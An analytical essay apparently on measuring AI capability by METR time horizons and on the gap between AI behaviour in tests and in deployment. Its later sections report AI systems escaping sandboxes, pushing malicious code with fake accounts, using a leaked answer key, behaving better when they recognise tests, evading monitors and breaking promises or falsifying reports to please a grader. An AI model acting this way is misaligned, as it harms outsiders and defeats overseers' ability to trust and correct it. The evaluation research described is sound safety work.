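The time horizon measures task length by the time humans need, though readoften mistake it for the time an AI system can work on its own. The systems are usually much faster than humans. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

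### Why better results can shorten the horizon

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alex Barry replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes and fitted the curve again. Although the altered results were better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The reason is that the two horizons come from one curve with a fixed shape. Horizons of 9 and 2 hours imply a slope of about 0.92, against 0.6 for the original fit. The two curves predict these success rates:

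| Task length | Original fit (h = 12, β = 0.6) | After the change (h = 9, β = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 20 hours | 42% | 32% |

The fitting procedure selects the curve that makes the observed results most probable. A failure on a one-minute task has a probability of 1.9% under the flatter curve but only 0.3% under the steeper one, so a handful of such failures is enough to favour the flatter curve. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little evidence against the flatter curve's higher success rates on long tasks. The curves cross at about five hours, so the flatter one falls to 80% success at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one.

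So about three of the 12 hours come from slips on tasks that take a person a few minutes. Such slips are probably weak evidence of how the system would do on a day's work. Capping the predicted success rate at 99.5% is one fix, because it allows for an occasional lapse on tasks of any length. Barry tried this and several other curve shapes.

An error in METR's own calculation had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which flattened every curve slightly. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

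### One AI system and several horizons

Barry's note concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6 because it then had the longest horizon, and the data constrain the curve least near the end of the suite. The same test runs give quite different values under different assumptions:

| Measurement model | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope shared by all AI systems | about 8 h 20 min |
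| Standard curve, corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Across all the curves he considers reasonable, the 50% horizons of recent systems fall by up to 35% and the 80% horizons rise by up to 100%.

METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, and training on them could explain why the time horizon drops when only private tasks are counted. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Most of the drop comes from excluding RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed one of these on every attempt, while its predecessor never had. It was also unusually good at this kind of work elsewhere. Barry explains that a few tasks can have a very large influence on the result, which seems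 right but gives little reassurance about the 12-hour estimate.

METR's published intervals account for the choice of tasks. METR randomly draws groups of related tasks, then tasks within those groups, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each sample. The resulting 95% interval often extends a factor of two in either direction. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was much wider, at 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) reports it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and adds that she does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

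Barry finds it reassuring that reasonable alternatives mostly stay within the intervals. All the values in the table do, though the lowest is only just inside. But the intervals show how the estimate would vary with other samples of tasks, and the alternatives in the table all lower it. This suggests an upward bias, so the middle of the interval was probably too high for this system, even if the interval was wide enough.

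To compare the curves' predictions, Barry left out one group of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The version with a shared slope did best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with their own tests, in which the shared slope beat METR's standard curve on 11 of 12 measures. Kwa explains that METR used the simpler method because its designers wanted one that people could easily understand, and because the intervals alone require some 300,000 separate fits.

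### How long the tasks really take

All these fits treat the length of each task as known, but Barry estimates that a single person's time is within a factor of three of the true length in only about 80% of cases, and that an expert's guess is within a factor of four equally often. The longest tasks are the worst documented. When METR (2026) released the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

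Random errors in estimated task length don't cancel out at the long end of the range. Suppose ten tasks each take eight hours, but their estimates range from three to 20 hours. A system that solves the tasks overestimated at 20 hours appears to handle 20-hour work, so its estimated horizon is too long.

To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this correction lowered the 50% horizon by 25% to 40% under METR's standard curve. The extrapolation is rough, and he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The correction also brought the estimates from four competing curves closer together. On the full suite, they ranged from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours before the correction, and from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes afterwards. Some of the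 apparent disagreement about the shape of the curve may therefore have been caused by errors in the task lengths.

Another correction raises the horizon instead. METR leaves out the times of people who failed a task, because they often failed for reasons unrelated to its length. But someone who gives up after six hours has provided some evidence that the task takes more than six hours, so counting failed attempts increases the estimated task lengths and therefore the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that this raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the two corrections were independent, a 36% cut for noise and this increase would together leave the horizon 6% to 18% below its original value.

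ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation, which widened the intervals by only 14%. That figure covers errors that are independent between tasks, but not an error shared by all of them. If METR's professionals were all faster or all slower than average by the typical difference between people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

A shared error of this kind is plausible because it depends partly on who counts as "a human expert". METR's professionals have about five years' experience on average but come to each task without background, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project would be faster, and Kwa says the same of top engineers such as the staff of AI companies. If such people set the standard, the measured length of every task would fall, and so would every time horizon, without any AI system getting worse. Timing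 more freelancers would not reduce this definitional uncertainty.

### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from three minutes to 30 takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. This encourages readers to treat the two as equal progress. The fitted curve is based on a related assumption, that multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI systems.

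Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 26 AI systems by replacing the straight line with a flexible one:

ln(odds of success) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the system's ability, and β and the function f are the same for all systems. The function converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can take any shape as long as difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. METR assumes the special case in which f is a straight line.

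The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI systems than one that takes two. Increasing the time horizon from three to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A flat stretch also makes the horizon unstable. Suppose a system passes 50% of two-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is two minutes. A new version that scores four percentage points higher at every length has a horizon of 30 minutes, which looks like a fifteenfold improvement. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian suspect that the improvement from there to 15 minutes was quite small.

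The flat stretch could come from the particular tasks METR chose at those lengths, since two-minute and half-hour tasks may require different skills. In any case, the leading systems passed it some time ago. Nguyen and Fithian's own version predicts success better than the straight line and changes the estimates most in this region. But converting the whole chart to their difficulty scale would not settle what counts as an equal gain, because whether equal steps represent equal gains is as doubtful on that scale as on the Epoch index.

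Even a perfect conversion from time to difficulty would describe only the average task, and tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. In one Bayesian fit of METR's data, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI systems as an average task 4.7 times as long. This variation has little effect on the 50% horizon but a large effect on the 80% horizon, which can be defined in two ways. To pass 80% of randomly chosen one-hour tasks, a system must pass many of the unusually hard ones. Passing a typical one-hour task 80% of the time is much easier, and in that fit the 80% horizons under the two definitions differ by a factor of about ten.

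### The doubling time

Growth rates vary far less across analyses than individual horizons do. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, including those that changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A little algebra explains why. Suppose that the horizon m months after some starting date is

h(m) = h₀ × 2^(m/d)

where h₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time in months. If every task is really half as long as METR thinks, h₀ is halved and d stays the same. An error that all tasks share therefore cancels out of the growth rate, while it goes straight into each horizon.

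An error that grows with task length distorts the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible cause, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but this cannot be tested with the public data. If METR did this, the long tasks would appear too short compared with the easy ones, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

Such an error changes the doubling time less when the trend spans more doublings. Kwa remarks that it makes little difference whether GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. There are 16.4 doublings from half a second to 12 hours and 13.8 from three seconds, so a sixfold error at one end changes the doubling time by less than a fifth. Growth from one hour to 27 hours, by contrast, contains only 4.75 doublings. If the longest tasks really take half as long as the experts guessed, the end point is 13.5 hours and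 there are 3.75 doublings, which makes the doubling time 27% longer.

This problem could affect the most recent figures. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the system's capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore used new and much longer tasks in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public AI systems reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If the estimates for the longest tasks were too high by a factor of two, the calculation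 above would give a doubling time of about 4.6 months instead of 3.6.

Even a doubling time of 4.6 months would be faster than the roughly seven months in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025. Doubling every seven months means growth of 3.3 times a year, compared with about sixfold for 4.6 months and tenfold for 3.6 months. A twofold error in the long tasks would therefore change the estimate of how much growth has sped up, but not the conclusion that it has.

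Predictions are less certain than the record of past growth. Four growth curves fit METR's results up to December 2025 about equally well. In one the horizon doubles at a steady rate, in two the growth keeps accelerating, and in the last it levels off. The levelling curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three all do. The steady curve reaches a horizon of 125 years at 80% success roughly 1.7 years later than the accelerating ones. METR rejects levelling curves because it sees no slowdown, and because small differences in early data lead to very different ceilings. This sensitivity to early data is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it can't show that there is none.

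Only some claims about the time horizon therefore hold when the measurement model changes. The horizon on checkable software tasks has grown from seconds to many hours since 2019, under any of the curves and any plausible correction to the task lengths. Large differences between AI systems also remain, because errors in the task lengths affect all the systems together. Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new system is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The exact horizon of a leading system is uncertain by at least a factor of two, and its 80% horizon depends even more on the curve. The predicted date for reaching a horizon of months or years depends mainly on the growth curve the forecaster chose.

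### Task lengths in companies' own research

These refits all use the same kind of task. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and usually a program to check the answer. The same method gives very different horizons for other kinds of work. Kwa reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, partly because AI systems are poor at reading the screen.

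OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, provides a comparison with the company's own research. OpenAI's systems complete 46% of delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) adds in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The systems succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running an AI system after training).

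Under METR's formula, if the tasks take three hours on average and the slope is 0.6, a success rate of 46% implies a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 14 minutes. These are rough estimates, because the slope comes from another system on other tasks. But the 80% figure is close to one that the writer Ramez Naam calculated from the company's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares METR-style horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal, the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

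Naam concludes that METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These ratios depend on a further measurement model, because he converts the systems' scores on the Epoch index into horizons instead of using horizons that METR measured. For OpenAI, 33 times 16 minutes is nearly nine hours at 80% success. A system with METR's highest new figure, a 50% horizon of 27 hours, would have an 80% horizon of only 2.7 hours if its slope were 0.6. That is about 12 times the 14 minutes calculated above. The gap is large by either method, but the figure of 33 is not reliable.

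Several differences between the two sets of tasks could produce a gap of this size. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, so work that takes them three hours might take one of METR's freelancers much longer. Part of the gap would then come from timing the tasks on different people. Naam attributes the gap to the selection of tasks that a program can mark. Kwa adds that developers can train AI systems on anything a program can mark, so such tasks tend to overstate performance elsewhere. METR has also found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

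Impossible tasks also affect time horizons, the 80% horizon most of all. If one delegated task in five can't be done as described, no AI system can pass more than 80% of the tasks, so even the best system has an 80% horizon close to zero.

METR has begun to test work that a program can't score. In one of the new tasks, AI systems design an evaluation for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. According to Faisal, the staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every system had been clearly below it a year earlier. These ratings show progress, but they don't give a doubling time because there are few tasks and the ratings aren't on a scale of human time.

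A claim about task length also means little without a success rate. In September, in an earlier report under the same title, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the 46%, because a system with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours and a slope of 0.6 would still pass about a fifth of 24-hour tasks.

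Naam's more important claim is about the growth rate, because it holds under most changes of measurement model. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. If AI performance improves at different rates on real work and on METR's tasks, no fixed conversion between them will hold, and the chart is a poor guide to the automation of research.

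But the tasks inside a company also change. OpenAI's September report describes researchers giving their AI systems increasingly complex work. If staff hand over harder three-hour tasks as the systems get much better, the success rate on three-hour tasks can stay flat. OpenAI could test this by running its October systems on a sample of the tasks researchers delegated in June.

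## From behaviour in tests to behaviour in use

Time horizons from METR's tasks overstate what AI systems can do inside OpenAI. Propensities are even harder to generalise from tests to real work, because they depend on circumstances, and evaluators often design those circumstances to provoke misbehaviour. Suppose an evaluator tests whether an AI system will break out of a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, by leaving a password within reach and setting a task that the system can't finish without it. If the system uses the password in 3 of 100 runs, its rate in that arrangement is 3%. Its rate in ordinary use could be different, because few users create that arrangement and the 100 runs weren't a random sample of what users do.

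The product that people use also differs from the one that evaluators test. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions from two benchmarks on bias and safety to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant. They asked each question three times per condition, through both the programming interface that evaluators normally use and the public ChatGPT website, with web search on and off. With search off, the website's answers were less accurate than the interface's on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points and, on one benchmark, left the website more accurate than the interface. The system often refused a question in one setting and answered it in another.

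The website adds its own instructions, filters and other software. Accuracy differed by only 2 to 3 points between the two routes, but such a difference can arise without the system noticing that it is being tested. The stakes also differ, since a wrong step can lose a real user money or data but usually harms nobody in a test. The system may also recognise the test and behave differently because of it.

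### The gap between the two rates

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the *test-to-deployment gap* as a simple difference:

gap = P_T − P_D

P_T is the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings, and P_D is its rate in settings like ordinary use. A negative gap between them means the system misbehaves less in tests than in use.

Their definition keeps the tasks the same and changes only the setting, which isolates the system's response to being in a test. But a published test rate also differs from the rate in real use because the tasks differ. The full gap therefore has two parts:

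P_T − P_D = (P_T − P_S) + (P_S − P_D)

Here P_D is the rate across everything people do with the system, and P_S is the rate on the test's tasks in a setting that looks like ordinary use.

In the password example, suppose that the system gives in to the temptation in 3% of test runs but would do so 12% of the time if the situation looked like ordinary work. Suppose also that the temptation comes up in one real session in 1,000, and that the system never misbehaves without it. The rate across all use is then 0.012%. The test rate is about 3 percentage points higher than this, a gap made up of −9 points from the setting and almost +12 from the choice of tasks. The published 3% is 250 times the overall rate in use, but a quarter of the rate in real sessions that contain the temptation. Ten million sessions a day would produce 1,200 incidents.

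This example also shows why a difference in percentage points is a poor guide to rare, severe behaviour. A rise from 0.001% in tests to 0.1% in use is about a tenth of a point, but it means a hundred times as many incidents.

An average over mixed settings can't show the gap between a system's rates of misbehaviour in test-like and ordinary settings. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary systems. One misbehaves in every test-like setting and never in ordinary ones, and the other misbehaves half the time in both. On an even mix of settings both score 50%, though the first has a gap of 100 points and the second has none. An evaluator therefore has to report the two rates separately, and the grader has to judge the same conduct alike in both settings. Consistent grading is difficult in practice, because someone who planted a password knows where to look for its use, while someone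 reading ordinary logs doesn't.

### Which claims survive a gap

Suppose an AI system schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues an aim of its own, in 5% of test runs. Its developer concludes that it will scheme in at most 10% of cases in use. By the definition above,

P_D = P_T − gap = 5% − gap

The conclusion is true only if testing suppresses the behaviour by no more than five percentage points. If testing suppresses it by 20 points, as Vishwarupe and colleagues suppose in their example, the rate in use is 25%, and the claim is false even though the test result looks comfortably safe. The same problem can arise when a high rate is the safe one. A system that refuses 98% of harmful requests in tests will fall short of "at least 95% in use" if testing raises the refusal rate by more than three points.

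Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims by what a gap does to them:

| Claim | Example | Effect of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| The system did this here | "It used a planted password in one test run" | Survives, for the conditions of the test |
| How often it happens | "It does so in 5% of sessions" | Weakens to a range, or to a one-sided limit if the gap's direction is known |
| The rate stays within a limit | "It does so in at most 10% of sessions" | Can reverse |
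| Any of these claims about use, when nobody can estimate the gap | "It will compete this well outside the contest" | Undetermined until better evidence arrives |

Evaluators sometimes argue that their tests are harsher than real life, so the test rate is an upper limit on the rate in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept such limits when the test does raise the rate. But a harsh test may also be easier for the system to recognise as a test. The planted temptation raises the rate while the system's suspicion lowers it, and evaluators can find out which effect is larger only by measuring.

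In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

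The claim that Mythos 5 did this holds however much tests differ from use. But the rate of 9 in 43, or 21%, may not apply in ordinary use, because few users run hacking exercises with the safeguards off.

The system may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, it often did reason this way, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in systems from other developers, and they recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the system reasons that it is in a simulation. This seems right, since a system that wrongly concludes that real people are simulated could make the same mistake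 in use.

The incident also shows that suspicion of a test doesn't always improve behaviour. A system may behave worse if it thinks nobody can get hurt. Test recognition can also raise a capability score. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount how Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that some questions looked like a benchmark, identified it as BrowseComp, a test of web research, and found and used the answer key. Evaluators can still report that the model answered these questions, but not that it found the answers by research.

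### How often AI systems recognise a test

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI set out its latest results from testing unreleased systems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those results, in 96% of runs of one test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

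The 96% is the share of runs in which the system considered that it might be in a test. It was in a test each time, but it may have considered the possibility without accepting it, and a system can believe it is being tested and still act as it would in use. The figure therefore measures evaluation awareness, not the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measures whether a model's awareness of being tested is connected to its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal state reviews each transcript of a behavioural audit, and an AI judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for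 Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on those choices. The judge could give a high score whether suspicion made the system more careful or more reckless.

Test recognition would matter less if systems suspected a test just as often in real use, because they would then behave similarly in both settings. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite evidence against this from an earlier interpretability study by Anthropic. Internal signs of test recognition appeared on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and on 16% of those in a test of destructive coding. They appeared in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The comparison isn't quite fair, since chats also differ from coding in many other ways, and real coding sessions would be a better baseline.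 The results also suggest that counting only written mentions of being tested misses much of a system's test awareness.

To measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change only whether the model recognises the test. Comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't isn't enough, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also offer the strongest temptations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran the simplest version of this experiment on a *honeypot*, a task with an obvious planted chance to cheat. In one of the two conditions, the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

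| AI system | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected the older system but removed about four fifths of the newer one's cheating. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. The line may also work partly as a reminder to behave well. A control line that encourages good conduct without mentioning a test could check this. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test without the line. If so, its 34% cheating rate without the line is lower than it would be if the model suspected nothing.

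Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, suggests the same thing. As Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise it, training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made the systems more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test and fell when they introduced such reasoning. Part of the apparent reduction from training may therefore have come from the systems' awareness that they were being tested.

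### What a fall from 39% to 3.1% supports

Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the system used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude systems did. Anthropic says this makes the system's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

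The obvious claim is that Mythos 5.2 breaks out of this sandbox, in tests, far less often than Mythos 5. The numbers support that directly. Whether it would also do so less often in ordinary-looking work depends on both systems' gaps. Writing T for a test rate, D for the rate on the same scenarios in ordinary settings and g for the gap,

D_old − D_new = (T_old − T_new) − (g_old − g_new)

The test rates differ by 35.9 points, so the improvement disappears in use only if testing lowers Mythos 5.2's rate by at least 35.9 points more than it lowers Mythos 5's. If testing does not affect Mythos 5's rate, it would have to lower Mythos 5.2's by 92%.

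This would be a very large effect, but not an absurd one. A single line removed 79% of Fable 5.2's cheating in peralice's honeypot, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying system with different safeguards. If testing suppressed sandbox escapes by the same proportion, the published rate of 3.1% would correspond to about 15% in ordinary settings, which is about five times higher but still well below 39%. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion for sandbox escapes as for cheating on a task, so the 15% only gives a sense of scale.

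The test rate alone places almost no limit on what an unsuspecting system would do. Suppose, for illustration, that Mythos 5.2 had suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios, as it did in AISI's separate test. If every escape had come from the remaining 4%, an overall rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of 3.1 / 4, or about 78%, among unsuspecting runs. Nothing suggests that the rate is that high, but the published numbers couldn't rule it out.

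Some evidence suggests that suspicion isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic's audits connected test awareness to Opus 5.5's choices in 36% of transcripts, compared with 43% for Mythos 5.2, and the two systems had almost the same escape rate. But the difference in awareness is modest, and the systems differ in other ways. For the separate July hacking tests, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer systems behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

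It is therefore reasonable to think that Mythos 5.2 is probably less prone than Mythos 5 to break out of a sandbox, but 3.1% is not a reasonable estimate of its rate in use. Even a perfect correction for test awareness would give only its rate in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which most users don't work in.

### Ways to estimate the gap

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit in which the evaluator gives the same version of the system the test's tasks in a setting built to match real use, then compares how often the behaviour occurs there and in the original test. The evaluator next removes features that might suggest a test, such as benchmark-style formatting, one at a time to see which ones change the gap. Developers who have records of real conversations can also replay them and let a new system continue them.

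Replay works only if the reconstructed setting is close enough to real use. Real use is varied, so Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend using several reconstructions and checking that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. Old conversations raise a further problem because they contain another system's replies and users' reactions to them. In a long task with tools, the new system soon takes a step the old one didn't, and someone has to simulate what the tools would have returned. The tasks people delegate also change, as they did at OpenAI, so last month's conversations may not resemble next month's.

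Another approach is to make the tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent tool responses and data can reveal a test, so both need to be believable. This approach assumes that evaluators can tell when a test is convincing. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest checking whether people can tell test transcripts from ordinary ones. It is encouraging if they do no better than chance, but an AI system may notice features that people miss. A test would also look more convincing than it is if the system suspected it was being tested but left this out of its written reasoning.

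Realism can also conflict with safety. In July, AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as was then its standard practice in hacking tests, and real people were affected. It has since ended that practice. A sealed network protects outsiders, but a system can detect that the network is sealed.

Researchers can instead alter the system's internal representation of being in a test. In *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (2026), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a system to add type hints (a kind of code annotation) during evaluations but not in use. They then added a fixed pattern of numbers to the network's internal activity to suppress its recognition of tests. The system behaved as if in use, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with testing. Because the researchers had trained the system to behave differently in tests,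 they knew how it should behave in use and could check that the method produced that behaviour.

Nobody knows the right answer for a system whose test awareness arose in ordinary training. The method assumes that the altered pattern represents only "this is a test". If the pattern also represents general caution, removing it will make the system behave worse than it would in use, and the estimate of danger will be too high. An evaluator can check for this by making the same alteration during ordinary work, where it should have little effect. If the system represents tests in several ways and the alteration removes only one, the estimate will be too low.

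The remaining approach is to monitor the system in real use, which measures P_D without a test. This assumes that the monitors notice misbehaviour. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) breaks this assumption down for systems used inside the companies that develop them. Monitors have to cover every place where the system works, be able to detect misbehaviour, and be trustworthy themselves, since they are often AI systems from the same developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on the company's monitoring of internal use and lists important limitations of that monitoring.

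If a monitor sees every session and people confirm its findings, the rate in use is

P_D = (confirmed cases / sessions) / s

where s is the share of real cases that the monitor catches. Two confirmed cases in 10,000 sessions mean a rate of 0.02% if it catches everything, and 0.04% if it catches half. AISI's tests suggest that s can be low. It asked systems to try to escape simulated sandboxes under the eye of a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier systems. The system had declined to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

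These attempts were made on request, so they measure the ability to avoid detection, not the tendency to try. They also expose a circularity in monitoring. Evaluators estimate s by testing the monitor on cases they have staged or already found, but a system that misbehaves unprompted may hide it differently. AISI treats its own counts of detected cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some. The uncertainty may also be growing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Monitoring real use also comes too late to inform the decision whether to release a system, though developers can monitor internal use first.

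No single method is enough, but they have different weaknesses. Replay misses situations that haven't come up yet, while a realistic test can create them. Altering the network's internal state can detect test awareness that doesn't appear in the model's output, and monitoring can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Similar rates for the same behaviour across these methods would be much better evidence than a low rate from any one of them.

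### Inferring a motive

Sometimes evaluators want to know why a system behaves well, because the reason affects what it will do in new situations. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a system's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the system behaves the same way in both cases, so no number of good results can show which it learned.

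*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a system's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Saying that a system has this motive is therefore a claim about how it would behave if those beliefs were different. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested such claims by changing the beliefs.

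They started with choices of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned one copy of a system on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which OpenAI's grader rewards single quotes and users prefer double. Another copy read the reverse. The documents covered only what each party prefers and never showed an AI system acting on it. If the system follows the grader, the two copies should write different code. The measure is

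Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂)

where R₁ is the rate of single quotes when the grader wants them and the users don't, R₂ is the rate when the preferences are swapped, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive Δ means that the system sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this to four stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European Union laws. Testing the six pairs with three style choices and in both directions required 36 fine-tuned copies for each stage. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader over each of the other parties rose from the early stages to the late ones. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and mixed on some others, including a set of realistic programming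 exercises.

They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The system had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Broken promises if the preferences are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

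Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and 68 at the late one. The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though it had also learned that leadership wanted the job finished. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the system could finish only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

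The design deals with several other explanations:

| Other explanation | What counts against it |
|---|---|
| The system assumes that users or developers want whatever the grader rewards | The documents give the other party the opposite preference |
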